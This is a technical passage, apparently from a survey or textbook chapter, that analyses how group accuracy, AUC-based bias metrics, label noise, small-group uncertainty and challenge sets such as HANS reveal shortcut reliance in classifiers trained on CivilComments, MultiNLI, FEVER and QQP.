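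In the training set, 15.3% of comments about other religions are toxic, about twice the rate among comments that mention no identity. A classifier that treated the mention of a religion as a sign of toxicity would therefore catch more of the toxic comments in this cell, so reliance on the identity cue cannot explain why accuracy there is only 57.4%.

The scarcity of toxic comments may explain ERM's low WGA, since they carry little weight in its average loss. When the text is ambiguous, "non-toxic" is usually the safer guess, so a model trained this way will miss many toxic comments, whether or not they mention an identity. The *WILDS* experiments support this explanation. Showing the model toxic and non-toxic comments equally often, without any information about identities, raised WGA from 56.0% to 69.2%. Group DRO with the two labels as its only groups had the same effect. *WILDS* then added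 information about one identity by also balancing on whether a comment mentioned Black people. The four methods that used this information scored between 65.6% and 70.0%, which is no real improvement over balancing the labels alone.

Jo and colleagues reach the same conclusion in an appendix, where they describe the dominant imbalance in the sixteen-cell evaluation as closer to class imbalance than to a spurious correlation within each class. The counts support this. In the training set of Waterbirds, the image dataset with pasted backgrounds, 1,057 waterbirds appear on water and only 56, the conflicting group, appear on land. In CivilComments, 17,784 toxic comments mention an identity and 12,731, the conflicting group, do not. The other conflicting group in CivilComments, harmless comments that mention an identity, makes up a third of the training set, so a model has many examples from which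 to learn that such comments are usually harmless.

An experiment with added label noise supports the same conclusion. Jo and colleagues flipped 30% of the training labels at random. AFR, which refits the last layer with more weight on examples that the first model predicted poorly, fell from 88.3% to 52.9% on Waterbirds but only from 66.2% to 63.3% on CivilComments. Their explanation is that emphasising poorly predicted examples is unwise when labels are noisy, so tuning produces nearly equal weights. Under heavy noise, AFR then does little more than balance the two classes, which is apparently enough to preserve most of its accuracy on CivilComments. They did not test class balancing separately, but the label-balanced model in *WILDS* comes close to such a test.

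In the table above, Group DRO and JTT raise WGA on the sixteen cells by roughly 10 to 12 points over ERM, while balancing the labels alone gained 13. Unless a method clearly beats a label-balanced baseline, its gain on this dataset is not evidence that it has reduced reliance on identity mentions.

### Comparing cells with the same label

The individual cells give better evidence of reliance. For each identity, the table below shows the share of comments that are toxic, calculated from Jo and colleagues' training counts, and the accuracies that *WILDS* reports for Group DRO on toxic and non-toxic comments. Because Group DRO evens out the losses on the two labels, the scarcity of toxic comments should matter much less than for ERM.

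| Identity mentioned | Toxic share in training | Accuracy on non-toxic | Accuracy on toxic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Christian | 9.1% | 92.6% | 69.2% |
| Female | 13.7% | 90.0% | 73.7% |
| Male | 14.9% | 88.4% | 75.1% |
| Other religions | 15.3% | 87.4% | 72.0% |
| Muslim | 22.4% | 80.7% | 72.1% |
| LGBTQ | 26.9% | 76.0% | 73.7% |
| White | 28.0% | 73.4% | 78.8% |
| Black | 31.4% | 72.2% | 79.6% |

Accuracy on harmless comments falls with each increase in the toxic share, from 92.6% for comments mentioning Christians to 72.2% for those mentioning Black people. Accuracy on toxic comments tends to rise, though less regularly. A classifier that has learned how often each identity goes with toxicity, and adjusts its outputs accordingly, should produce this pattern. The pattern is not visible in the model's averaged WGA of 69.1%.

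Even here, the lowest average accuracy is in the cell for toxic comments about Christians. A shortcut could contribute to that figure, since comments about Christians are toxic less often than the average training comment, and a model that has learned this would be less likely to label them toxic. In this dataset, some identities raise the odds of toxicity a lot and others barely do, so a partition that merges them into "any identity" treats different cues as one.

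The table doesn't prove that the model reacts to the identity itself. Identities that attract more abuse may also attract more argument that is heated but acceptable, and harmless comments about race could be harder to judge than harmless comments about churches. One way to check would be to train a separate model on each identity to estimate the best accuracy possible for it. *WILDS* rules this out because the cells are too small. Comments about Black people, for example, make up less than 4% of the training data.

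### Metrics without a threshold

All the accuracies so far depend on a threshold. The classifier produces a score between 0 and 1 and calls a comment toxic if the score exceeds 0.5. Rare labels push scores down, so many toxic comments end up below 0.5 even when the model ranks them above most harmless ones. Borkan and colleagues designed their metrics to avoid this problem. They build on the AUC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the probability that a randomly chosen toxic comment gets a higher score $s$ than a randomly chosen non-toxic one:

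$$\mathrm{AUC} = \Pr\big(s(x_{\text{toxic}}) > s(x_{\text{non-toxic}})\big)$$

AUC equals 1 for a perfect ranking and 0.5 for random scores, and it does not depend on how many toxic and non-toxic comments the test set contains. For a given identity, Borkan and colleagues call the comments that mention it the subgroup and all others the background, and compute three AUCs from different combinations of these comments.

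| Metric | Non-toxic comments from | Toxic comments from | What a low value indicates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subgroup AUC | subgroup | subgroup | The model cannot tell toxic from harmless among comments that mention the identity |
| BPSN AUC (background positive, subgroup negative) | subgroup | background | Harmless comments with the identity score too high, which leads to false alarms |
| BNSP AUC (background negative, subgroup positive) | background | subgroup | Toxic comments with the identity score too low, which leads to misses |

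Treating an identity mention as a sign of toxicity should lower BPSN AUC and leave BNSP AUC high. In one simulated example from Borkan and colleagues, every comment in the subgroup gets a score that is much too high. BPSN AUC drops to 0.76, while BNSP AUC is 1.0. Subgroup AUC also stays at 1.0 because the order within the subgroup has not changed.

A smaller shift can leave all three AUCs near 1, since harmless comments in the subgroup may score higher than they should and still stay below the toxic ones. For such cases Borkan and colleagues add the *average equality gap*, which compares comments with the same label. For toxic comments it is

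$$\frac12 - \Pr\big(s(x_{\text{background}}) > s(x_{\text{subgroup}})\big)$$

and there is an equivalent for non-toxic comments. It is zero if neither side tends to score higher, and approaches 0.5 if the subgroup nearly always does. Whether a small shift matters depends on how people use the scores, and Borkan and colleagues leave that to the user.

The metrics were tested on two versions of the toxicity model behind Perspective, a public scoring service. On 77,000 simple template sentences, the first version had a BPSN AUC of 0.43 for the word "homosexual", meaning that a harmless sentence with that word was more likely than not to score above a toxic sentence without it. The developers then added harmless comments containing such words to the training data, and a later version reached 0.91. Both versions showed more bias on real comments than on the templates. This bias mostly raised toxicity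 scores, most strongly for comments that mentioned Black, gay or Jewish people.

*Fair and Calibrated Toxicity Detection with Robust Training and Abstention* (Surana, 2026) applies the three AUCs to a DistilBERT trained on 160,000 comments. In the table below, "reweighted" means that rarer combinations of identity and label were given more weight in training.

| Identity | Subgroup AUC, ERM | BPSN AUC, ERM | BPSN AUC, reweighted | BNSP AUC, ERM | BNSP AUC, reweighted |
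|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 0.763 | 0.780 | 0.884 | 0.948 | 0.830 |
| Male | 0.910 | 0.865 | 0.925 | 0.964 | 0.857 |
| Female | 0.902 | 0.880 | 0.940 | 0.954 | 0.852 |
| Christian | 0.933 | 0.912 | 0.972 | 0.951 | 0.831 |

Under ERM, BPSN AUC is below BNSP AUC for every identity in the table, so the errors lean towards false alarms. WGA suggests the opposite, because the errors in its worst cell are missed toxic comments. Both results are correct, since the model misses many toxic comments of all kinds at a threshold of 0.5 and also ranks harmless comments that mention an identity too high. Only the ranking result bears on the shortcut.

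The model's scores for comments about white people seem to be too high in general. The low BPSN AUC for this subgroup is probably partly due to the comments being hard to judge, since even the subgroup AUC is only 0.763. But if difficulty merely scattered the scores in both directions, BNSP AUC would also be low, and it is 0.948, slightly above the model's overall AUC of 0.940.

Reweighting raised BPSN AUC for all eight identities that Surana examined and lowered BNSP AUC wherever there were enough toxic comments to compute it. In the four rows above, it overcorrected, and missed toxic comments became a larger problem than false alarms. The subgroup AUCs hardly changed, so reweighting moved whole subgroups down the ranking without making the model better at telling toxic from harmless comments within them.

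A higher AUC also doesn't guarantee fewer errors at the threshold in use. For comments about white people, Surana's ERM model had an error rate 19.9 points above the background. After reweighting, the gap grew to 21.7 points, even though BPSN AUC rose from 0.780 to 0.884. Reweighting lowered the scores of most harmless comments in the subgroup, but it also raised the share scoring above 0.99 from zero to 3.8%.

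These subgroups are small, with 276 comments about white people and 83 about Jewish people in the test set. The background probably also includes comments that mention identities but were never tagged, since Surana sampled from the full release and only a quarter of it has identity tags. The ERM results still point in the same direction as those Borkan and colleagues found for a different model on much more data.

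Eight identities with three AUCs each make 24 numbers, which is awkward for a ranking of models. A competition on the data-science site Kaggle combined them with a power mean over nine identities, as *Empirical Analysis of Multi-Task Learning for Reducing Model Bias* (2019) describes. With $m_s$ as one kind of AUC for identity $s$, the formula is

$$M_p = \Big(\frac{1}{N}\sum_{s=1}^{N} m_s^{\,p}\Big)^{1/p}$$

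When $p$ is negative, low values count for more than high ones, and the result approaches the minimum as $p$ becomes more negative. This is similar to taking the worst group's value, but it depends less on a single noisy cell.

### Errors in the labels themselves

Borkan and colleagues assume that the test labels are reliable and acknowledge that this is a significant assumption. Toxicity is partly a matter of opinion, and ten annotators are a small sample. Suppose 40% of all possible annotators would call a comment toxic, so the correct majority label is "non-toxic". If five of ten votes are enough for the toxic label, the comment has a 37% chance of being mislabeled. With a hundred annotators the chance would be about 3%, but only some comments had that many.

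Such errors make up a far larger share of the toxic cells than of the harmless ones, because harmless comments are much more common. If the vote mislabelled 3% of comments regardless of their content, about 750 harmless comments among the 26,738 training comments about Christians would be labelled toxic. The toxic cell has 2,446 comments, so nearly a third of its labels would be wrong, and a perfect classifier would score only 69% there. At the same error rate, a perfect classifier would score 93% on the toxic cell for comments about Black people, where toxicity is more common.

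The actual error rate is unknown and unlikely to be uniform. Still, the example shows that ordinary label noise, without any shortcut, could produce both the low accuracy on toxic cells and its tendency to rise with the toxic share. Label noise affects the non-toxic cells much less. With the same 3% of errors, a perfect classifier would score 99.8% on harmless comments about Christians and 98.7% on those about Black people, a difference of about one point. The *WILDS* model's difference is twenty points. Uniform noise therefore can't explain the trend on harmless comments, which makes that trend the stronger evidence of reliance on identities.

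Label noise that varies by identity is harder to rule out. *WILDS* raises the possibility that annotators disagree more often about comments on some groups than on others. If they disagree most about race, more of the harmless comments about Black and white people would be mislabeled or borderline, and any classifier would be less accurate on them. Published tables of cell accuracies can't show whether this happens, because the majority vote discards the fraction of annotators who chose each label. One could use the original fractions to compare accuracy only on comments where nearly all annotators agreed.

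The identity tags also contain errors. Borkan and colleagues chose human judgement over word lists in order to catch references such as "same-sex marriage" and "people who do not believe in any god". The attribute therefore records what a comment is about, while a classifier may have learned to react to particular words. Annotators also miss some mentions, and if only 40% of them notice one, the majority vote records the comment as having none. These errors mix the groups and make them look more alike. If a classifier gets 95% of harmless comments without an identity right and 85% of those with one, and a fifth of the comments tagged with an identity don't really have one, the measured accuracy on the tagged comments is 87%, so the measured difference is 8 points instead of the true 10.

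## Group accuracy on MultiNLI, FEVER and QQP

MultiNLI is easier to interpret than CivilComments in one respect. Its three labels are equally common, so a low score in one group can't come from a general tendency to avoid a rare label. Its best-known shortcut, negation in the hypothesis, is also a much stronger cue than the mention of an identity in CivilComments.

### Six groups by negation on MultiNLI

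The usual partition comes from Sagawa and colleagues, who crossed the presence or absence of four negation words ("nobody", "no", "never" and "nothing") with the three labels to form six groups. Their training set has 206,175 pairs. Izmailov, Kirichenko and colleagues (2022) list the size of each group in *On Feature Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlations*.

| | No negation word | Negation word |
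|---|---|---|
| Contradiction | 57,498 | 11,158 |
| Entailment | 67,376 | 1,521 |
| Neutral | 66,630 | 1,992 |
| Share contradiction | 30.0% | 76.1% |

About three quarters of the MultiNLI hypotheses with a negation word are contradictions, whereas only 16% of the CivilComments texts that mention an identity are toxic. Contradiction is a more common label overall than toxicity, so an odds ratio gives a fairer comparison. The odds of contradiction are 11,158 to 3,513 with a negation word and 57,498 to 134,006 without one, a ratio of about 7.4. The ratio for identity mentions and toxicity is 2.3. If a classifier multiplies the odds of contradiction by 7.4 whenever it detects a negation word, a pair that would otherwise get a 10% chance of contradiction gets 45%. With a ratio of 2.3, it would get only 20%.

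The cue is strong, but only 7% of the pairs contain one of the four words. A program that outputs "contradiction" for those pairs and "entailment" for all others would get 38.1% of the training set right, less than five percentage points better than always outputting "entailment". A classifier could therefore rely heavily on negation words but gain very little average accuracy from them.

The 1,521 entailed and 1,992 neutral pairs with a negation word are the most important conflicting examples, and together they make up 1.7% of the training set. Contradictions without a negation word also conflict with the shortcut, but only weakly, because contradictions make up 30% of the pairs without a negation word, compared with 33% of all pairs.

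### Scores on the six groups

The table shows worst-group accuracy (WGA) for BERT on this partition. The most recent column is from *Spurious Correlation-Aware Embedding Regularization for Worst-Group Robustness* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2025), which took its ERM and Group DRO figures from an earlier benchmark study.

| Method | Sagawa and colleagues | Izmailov and colleagues | Park and colleagues |
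|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 66.4% | 67.5% | 66.8% |
| ERM with the three labels balanced | – | 68.0% | – |
| ERM with the six groups balanced | 64.8% | 62.0% | – |
| DFR | – | 72.6% | – |
| Group DRO | 77.7% | 73.5% | 76.0% |
| SCER | – | – | 76.8% |

Balancing the labels has no real effect on MultiNLI, as expected, since they are already balanced. On CivilComments, balancing raised WGA by 13 points, about as much as Group DRO did. Group DRO's gain on MultiNLI must therefore come from something else, most likely its use of the attribute.

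It is less obvious why balancing all six groups fails. Both papers balance them by drawing training examples from each group equally often, so the network trains on each of the 1,521 entailed pairs with a negation word about 44 times as often as on the average entailed pair without one. Sagawa and colleagues suggest that this overemphasises the rare group at the expense of the others. Group DRO adjusts the group weights during training according to the current losses, so it can stop emphasising a group once the network fits it well.

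Memorisation contributes to low worst-group accuracy (WGA) in testing. When Sagawa and colleagues trained BERT with ERM for twenty passes through the data, its WGA was 99.9% in training and 65.7% in testing. Average accuracy fell about half as much, from 99.9% to 82.5%. The network had learned the right answer for almost every conflicting training pair, but apparently didn't generalise as well to new ones. A low WGA in testing therefore doesn't imply that the training errors were concentrated in the conflicting groups.

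SCER, the method of Park and colleagues, works on the network's internal representation of the sentence pairs. For each label, it takes the difference between the average representation of pairs with a negation word and pairs without one, then averages these differences across labels to get a direction that represents the shortcut. It gets a direction for the task from the differences between labels, with the presence of a negation word held fixed. SCER then penalizes the last layer for weighting the shortcut direction and rewards it for weighting the task direction. It reaches 76.8%, which is 0.8 points above the Group DRO figure in the same column but 0.9 points below the one that Sagawa and colleagues reported in 2019, so six years of new methods have produced little visible progress for BERT on these six groups.

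The three Group DRO scores span more than four points, although the method, model and partition are nominally the same. Differences of a point or two between methods from different papers are therefore hard to interpret. The ERM scores agree to within about one point.

A small group gap can also be misleading. Park and colleagues include PDE, which starts with a small group-balanced training set and gradually adds more data. On MultiNLI, its average accuracy is 69.1% and its WGA is 65.8%, a gap of 3.3 points, compared with 14.1 for ERM. But PDE's WGA is a point lower than ERM's, and its gap is smaller because it is less accurate on the other groups.

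### Which group is the worst

Tables of WGA usually omit the name of the group with the lowest accuracy. The standard deviations that Sagawa and colleagues give with their scores offer a clue, because they calculated them from the binomial formula, which depends on the group's size. For ERM the standard deviation is 1.6 points at an accuracy of 66.4%, so

$$n \approx \frac{0.664 \times 0.336}{0.016^2} \approx 870$$

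The test set is 30% of the data and the training set is 50%, so the test set should contain about 910 entailed pairs with a negation word and about 1,200 neutral ones. The standard deviations fit the size of the entailed group better. This is only weak evidence that the entailed group was the worst, since the standard deviations might be based on the smallest group's size regardless of which group was worst.

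Chen and colleagues identify their worst group as the neutral pairs with negation. They used the longer list of seventeen words and the standard split of MultiNLI, so the two findings do not necessarily conflict. Their accuracies for JTT can be compared within each label.

| Label | No negation | Negation | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contradiction | 82.8% | 91.9% | +9.1 |
| Entailment | 82.6% | 79.5% | −3.1 |
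| Neutral | 81.2% | 75.5% | −5.7 |

Accuracy is higher with negation when the correct label is contradiction, and lower when it is entailment or neutral. A classifier that treats negation as a sign of contradiction should produce this pattern. If negated sentences were simply harder to process, accuracy on contradictions should fall too. The differences are modest, but these are results for JTT, a method for reducing them. Under ERM, accuracy on neutral pairs with negation was 72.0%, 3.5 points lower than under JTT.

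### Better starting models

The choice of pretrained model affects WGA at least as much as the choice of training method. Izmailov and colleagues trained several models on MultiNLI with ERM and then applied DFR. The first row shows a BERT-base network trained from random initial weights, without pretraining. DeBERTa is a later model similar to BERT.

| Starting model | Average, ERM | WGA, ERM | WGA, DFR |
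|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base, random weights | 59.1% | 26.0% | 45.4% |
| BERT-base | 82.3% | 66.1% | 73.8% |
| BERT-large | 84.6% | 70.6% | 76.6% |
| DeBERTa-base | 88.9% | 80.4% | 82.3% |
| DeBERTa-large | 90.2% | 81.2% | 84.8% |

DeBERTa-base trained with plain ERM has a higher WGA than BERT trained with any method in the earlier table. The group gap also shrinks, from 33 points for the random network to 16 for BERT-base and 9 for each DeBERTa model. A network that can't determine how two sentences relate has little to rely on except cues such as negation. As the network gets better at the task, its answers presumably depend less on these cues.

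Izmailov and colleagues also measured how easily the attribute can be read from the network's internal representation, by refitting the last layer to predict whether the hypothesis contains a negation word instead of predicting the label. For BERT-base, the WGA of this prediction was 69.9% before training on MultiNLI and 83.6% afterwards. Training therefore made the shortcut easier to read, but it did the same for the correct label, where WGA after DFR rose from 37.4% to 73.8%. This measurement shows that the network represents negation, but it is not evidence that the network misuses it, because any competent reader must represent negation too.

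Ordinary training settings also affect WGA. Paranjape, Dasigi and colleagues (2022), in *AGRO*, trained RoBERTa-base with ERM for three epochs at a batch size of 32 and got a WGA of 73.0%. Training for fifteen epochs at a batch size of 128 raised it to 77.3%, while average accuracy rose only from 86.7% to 87.0%. A new method that uses the longer schedule could therefore beat an older baseline by four points without reducing the model's reliance on negation. For DeBERTa-base under ERM, *AGRO* reports 75.8% in its main results and 84.8% in an appendix, while Izmailov and colleagues report 80.4%.

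### What four words miss

Izmailov and colleagues illustrate each group with an example from the data. Their example for "contradiction, no negation" is the hypothesis "he sat the entire time and didn't move", which contains a negation. The four-word list omits "didn't", "not", "none" and "neither".

In Chen and colleagues' test set, where the list has seventeen words, neutral pairs with negation make up about 3.5% of all pairs. Under the four-word list, they make up 1.0% of the training set. This suggests that roughly 2.5% of all pairs are neutral pairs whose negation only the longer list catches. These would make up about 8% of the "neutral, no negation" group under the shorter list, so even if a classifier did 10 points worse on them, the group's accuracy would fall by less than a point. The more serious consequence is that most neutral hypotheses with some form of negation never enter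 the worst group. WGA under the four-word list measures how a classifier reacts to those four words and may be a poor guide to how it reacts to "not", the most common negation in English.

The words added to a longer list may not all be associated with the same label. Chen and colleagues' list includes "only", but Paranjape and colleagues' automatic search for error-prone groups in MultiNLI found a group of neutral pairs whose hypotheses contained qualifiers such as "all", "only" and "solely". If "only" is associated with the neutral label, the longer list counts neutral examples with "only" in the hypothesis as conflicting with the shortcut when they are aligned with it. This may be one reason why Chen and colleagues' ERM model scores 72.0% on its worst group, compared with 66% to 68% for the models in the first table of scores. Their training set is also nearly twice as large, which should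 help.

Neither list takes account of the premise. In Izmailov and colleagues' example of an entailed pair with negation, a lawyer "did not know" something in the premise and "had no idea" in the hypothesis. Both sentences are negative, so the negation in the hypothesis restates the premise. A different inference is required when only the hypothesis is negative, as when "the shop was shut" entails "nobody could buy anything". The partition puts both kinds of pair in one group, and a classifier could do well on one kind and badly on the other.

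### FEVER: negation words crossed with three verdicts

For FEVER, Chen and colleagues used the same list of seventeen words, which includes both ordinary negations and words that imply a negative outcome, such as "refused" and "unable". The table shows the size of each training group and the test accuracy of a BERT classifier trained with JTT.

| Label | Training claims, no negation | Training claims, negation | Accuracy, no negation | Accuracy, negation |
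|---|---|---|---|---|
| REFUTES | 27,575 | 14,275 | 79.9% | 93.8% |
| SUPPORTS | 99,303 | 1,267 | 94.7% | 50.5% |
| NOT ENOUGH INFO | 34,633 | 1,006 | 82.5% | 71.5% |

In FEVER, the odds ratio between negation and the REFUTES label is about 30, four times the ratio between negation and contradiction in MultiNLI. A classifier that multiplied its odds of REFUTES by 30 when a claim contained negation would raise a 10% probability to 77%. Negation is also slightly more common in FEVER, where it appears in 9% of claims.

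The differences within each label are correspondingly larger. Accuracy on supported claims with a negation, such as the one about Luis Fonsi's stage name, is 50.5%, 44 points lower than on supported claims without one. ERM does slightly worse, with an average accuracy of 87.8% and a WGA of 48.6%, and its worst group is the same. SUPPORTS is the most common label in training, at 56% of claims, so a preference for common labels would raise accuracy on this group. Label rarity therefore can't explain the low WGA on FEVER, although the rarity of the toxic label could explain most of the low WGA on CivilComments.

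The evidence still affects the classifier's output. If the classifier answered REFUTES exactly when it detected a negation, it would get 0% on both conflicting groups, but it gets half of one and most of the other right. When a supported claim contains a negation, though, the evidence often isn't enough to outweigh it.

Two other explanations could account for part of the 44 points. One is that supported claims with a negation are harder to classify. An encyclopedia mostly states what is true, so a classifier usually has to infer that someone does *not* do something from a positive statement. Refuting "Nice & Slow was released in 1968" only requires comparing dates. Group accuracy can't separate this difficulty from reliance on the cue.

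The claim about "Nice & Slow" also illustrates the other explanation, label errors. The evidence gives the year as 1998, but the annotated label is SUPPORTS. Chen and colleagues' method flagged this training example as an outlier because the network's representation of it was far from the average for its label. They checked 100 random outliers and found 24 annotation errors, compared with one in 100 ordinary examples. As in CivilComments, label errors matter most when examples from a large group are mislabelled into a small one. There are eleven times as many refuted claims with a negation as supported ones, so if annotators wrongly marked 1% of those refuted claims as supported, about 11% of the supported group would be mislabelled.

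Label noise could explain all of ERM's errors on this group only if annotators had marked more than 4% of the refuted claims with a negation as supported. Chen and colleagues found that only one in 100 ordinary examples was mislabeled, although errors could be more common among negated claims, which are easy to misread. Label noise probably explains some of the gap between 48.6% and the accuracy on other supported claims, but seems unlikely to explain most of it.

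### How uncertain a score on sixty claims is

Supported claims with a negation make up 0.5% of the 11,710 claims in the FEVER test set, or about 59 claims. ERM's accuracy on them is 48.6%, with an approximate 95% confidence interval (1.96 standard errors on either side) of ± 12.8 points, or roughly 36% to 61%. The next table adds the same kind of interval for MultiNLI, with the size of the smallest group estimated from its share of the training data. The last row gives the interval for the same accuracy if the four-word list were applied to the standard test set of 9,832 pairs that Chen and colleagues used.

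| Test set and group | Size | Accuracy | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| FEVER, supported with negation | about 59 | 48.6% | 36% to 61% |
| MultiNLI, entailed with negation, 30% test split | about 910 | 66.4% | 63% to 69% |
| MultiNLI, entailed with negation, standard test set | about 73 | 66.4% | 56% to 77% |

On the larger MultiNLI split, Group DRO's accuracy of 77.7% has an interval of about 75% to 80%, well above ERM's. On the standard test set, the two intervals would overlap. Sagawa and colleagues' eleven-point gain is convincing because they gave up nearly half of the training data for larger validation and test sets.

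Small groups also bias the minimum downwards. Suppose two groups are equally hard and each measured accuracy has a standard error of $\sigma$. On average, the lower measurement is then $\sigma/\sqrt{\pi}$ below the true accuracy. For two groups of 73 pairs, with a standard error of 5.5 points, this bias is about 3 points. For groups of 910, it is less than 1 point.

Papers often report the standard deviation over repeated training runs, which measures how much the score depends on randomness in training. For ERM on FEVER's worst group, it was 0.7 points over five runs. All five classifiers were tested on the same 59 supported claims with negations, so the score could still be very different on another sample of that size.

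JTT's advantage over ERM on this group is 1.9 points, or about one claim. Because both methods are tested on the same claims, counting only the claims they classify differently gives a more precise comparison than the wide intervals do. But a difference of about one claim is still much too small to support a conclusion, and JTT's own scores varied by 3.5 points between runs.

None of this is visible in the average accuracy. If ERM got every supported claim with a negation right, its average accuracy on FEVER would rise by about a quarter of a point. Collecting more test data at random would be a very inefficient way to measure accuracy on this group more precisely. An interval of ±3 points around 50% requires about 1,070 examples from the group. Because the group makes up 0.5% of all claims, the test set would need some 213,000 claims, more than the roughly 201,000 in the training, development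 and test sets together.

### A second MultiNLI partition, by word overlap

Negation is only one of the known shortcuts in MultiNLI. Paranjape and colleagues also grouped the pairs by word overlap, which goes with entailment. They counted the distinct words that occur in both sentences and divided by the length of the hypothesis:

$$\mathrm{overlap} = \frac{\text{distinct words in both premise and hypothesis}}{\text{length of the hypothesis}}$$

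A pair has high overlap if the result exceeds 0.9. A hypothesis of ten words or fewer meets this cut-off only if all its words are in the premise, because nine out of ten is exactly 0.9. In one of Izmailov and colleagues' examples of an entailed pair, the hypothesis is "the patients have time and interest, unlike emergency physicians". Seven of its nine words are in the premise, so the pair's overlap is 0.78, which counts as low.

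The definition of "length" can also change an example's group. "The doctor mentioned the manager" has five words but four distinct ones, because "the" occurs twice. Its overlap with "The doctor mentioned the manager who ran" is 4/4 if length counts distinct words, but 4/5 if it counts every word, which puts this textbook case of the overlap shortcut in the low-overlap group.

The table gives Paranjape and colleagues' results for DeBERTa-base. The last two columns each show worst-group accuracy for one shortcut. The researchers trained Group DRO on the negation groups alone.

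| Method | Average | Worst group, negation | Worst group, overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 87.0% | 75.8% | 45.5% |
| Group DRO on negation | 84.8% | 84.2% | 43.1% |
| JTT | 79.6% | 71.9% | 48.2% |
| AGRO | 85.3% | 82.3% | 51.8% |

The negation and overlap partitions measure different failures. Group DRO raised the negation score by 8.4 points and lowered the overlap score by 2.4. With RoBERTa-base, it gained 4.3 points on negation and lost 5.2 on overlap. JTT on DeBERTa gained on overlap and lost on negation. Of the four methods in the table, Group DRO ranks first on negation and last on overlap.

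With DeBERTa, Group DRO lowered average accuracy by 2.2 points, about as much as it lowered the overlap score, so these figures don't support the conclusion that a classifier kept from using negation relies on overlap instead. With RoBERTa, the average fell by 2.5 points and the overlap score fell by more. Training against the negation shortcut did not reduce errors on the overlap groups for either model.

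DeBERTa's worst-group accuracy (WGA) on MultiNLI is 75.8% on the negation partition, but the same classifier gets 45.5% on the overlap partition, so WGA depends on which groups someone thought to define. The low accuracy on the overlap partition isn't due entirely to the shortcut. The worst group is probably high-overlap pairs that are not entailed, where the whole difference in meaning may depend on word order or a single omitted word. Such pairs would be among the harder ones for any reader. HANS, a challenge set, tests the overlap shortcut more directly.

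AGRO, the method in the last row, works without anyone naming a shortcut. A second network groups the training examples to make the worst group's loss as high as possible, and the classifier then trains to lower that loss. AGRO improved both scores over ERM, but it still misclassified nearly half the examples in the worst overlap group.

The groups AGRO found suggest that negation and overlap are not the only shortcuts. Besides the neutral pairs with "only" and "all", it found contradictions in which the two sentences contained antonyms, such as north and south, and others in which they contained different numbers. To test whether the groups had a recognisable common feature, Paranjape and colleagues showed people several members of a group and asked which of two further examples also belonged to it. Across MultiNLI and two other datasets, people chose correctly 70% of the time, compared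 with the 50% expected from guessing. Some of the groups are evidently coherent, but they may not all correspond to shortcuts, because antonyms, for example, often do make two sentences contradict each other.

### QQP: overlap bins crossed with the duplicate label

Paranjape and colleagues also trained on QQP, but they treated it as a dataset whose groups are unknown and measured robustness on *PAWS*, a separate challenge set of question pairs with the same words in a different order. One can still compute group accuracies on QQP itself, by the method they used for overlap on MultiNLI. The two questions in a pair have equal status, so a symmetric measure suits them better. If $W_1$ and $W_2$ are the sets of distinct words in the two questions, a common choice is

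$$J = \frac{|W_1 \cap W_2|}{|W_1 \cup W_2|}$$

the number of shared words divided by the number of words that occur in either question. It runs from 0 for no shared words to 1 for identical sets.

In the invented pair "How do I cook rice in a microwave?" and "How do I cook pasta in a microwave?", each question has eight distinct words. The questions share seven words and contain nine distinct words between them, so $J$ is 7/9, or 0.78. The correct label is "not duplicate", so the pair conflicts with the shortcut at a cut-off of 0.7, where its overlap is high, but aligns with it at 0.8, where its overlap is low. Dividing the number of shared words by the length of one question instead gives 7/8, or 0.88, which is above both cut-offs. The pair about smart and dumb dogs has the same nine words in each question, so its overlap is high under any of these choices.

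The cut-off can change the result for a whole test set. Suppose a classifier gets the following accuracies on 10,000 question pairs, for an average of 90.6%.

| Overlap $J$ | Non-duplicates | Accuracy | Duplicates | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| below 0.4 | 4,000 | 97% | 1,000 | 75% |
| 0.4 to 0.6 | 1,600 | 90% | 1,200 | 87% |
| 0.6 to 0.8 | 600 | 78% | 1,000 | 94% |
| 0.8 and above | 100 | 50% | 500 | 98% |

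To get four groups, one picks an overlap cut-off and merges the bins on each side of it. With a cut-off of 0.6, for example, the high-overlap non-duplicates come from two bins, of 600 and 100 pairs. The classifier gets 468 and 50 of these right, so its accuracy on the group is 518/700, or 74.0%.

| Cut-off | Worst group | WGA | Group gap | Aligned minus conflicting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | Duplicates, low overlap | 75.0% | 15.6 | 12.8 |
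| 0.6 | Non-duplicates, high overlap | 74.0% | 16.6 | 15.3 |
| 0.8 | Non-duplicates, high overlap | 50.0% | 40.6 | 9.3 |

All three rows describe the same classifier and the same answers. When the cut-off rises from 0.6 to 0.8, the group gap more than doubles because the stricter cut-off isolates the 100 most misleading pairs. The difference between aligned and conflicting examples falls by more than a third because the conflicting examples now include every duplicate below 0.8, most of which the classifier gets right. An experimenter who chose the cut-off and the definition of "gap" after seeing the results could report anything from 9 to 41 points.

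A strict cut-off also brings back the problem of small groups. The 50.0% in the last row is based on 100 pairs, so its 95% interval runs from 40% to 60%.

For these reasons, the accuracies in the separate bins are more informative than any single gap. In the example, as overlap rises, accuracy falls steadily on non-duplicates and climbs on duplicates. A reader can see both trends without choosing a cut-off, and can also see how few pairs the most extreme bin contains. One would expect these trends from a classifier that relies on overlap, but a careful human reader might show weaker versions of both, because duplicates are harder to recognise when they share no words, and non-duplicates are easier to mistake for duplicates when they differ by only one word. To estimate how much of each slope is due to the shortcut, one would need to measure the slopes for people who answer the same pairs.

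## Challenge sets built against the shortcut

Conflicting examples are scarce in natural test sets, which makes reliance on a shortcut hard to measure precisely. A *challenge set* avoids this problem because researchers write or generate as many conflicting examples as they need. They train a classifier on the natural dataset as usual, test it on both the original test set and the challenge set, and report the difference:

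$$\text{drop} = \mathrm{acc}_{\mathrm{original}} - \mathrm{acc}_{\mathrm{challenge}}$$

The best-known challenge sets for the three sentence-pair datasets are HANS for MultiNLI, Symmetric FEVER for FEVER and PAWS for QQP.

### HANS: sentence templates for MultiNLI

*Right for the Wrong Reasons* (McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen, 2019) introduced HANS (Heuristic Analysis for NLI Systems) to test for three rules that a classifier might learn from MultiNLI instead of learning inference. Under each rule, the premise entails any hypothesis of a certain form.

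| Heuristic | The hypothesis consists of | Rule gives the right answer | Rule gives the wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lexical overlap | words from the premise, in any order | The lawyer was advised by the actor. / The actor advised the lawyer. | The doctors visited the lawyer. / The lawyer visited the doctors. |
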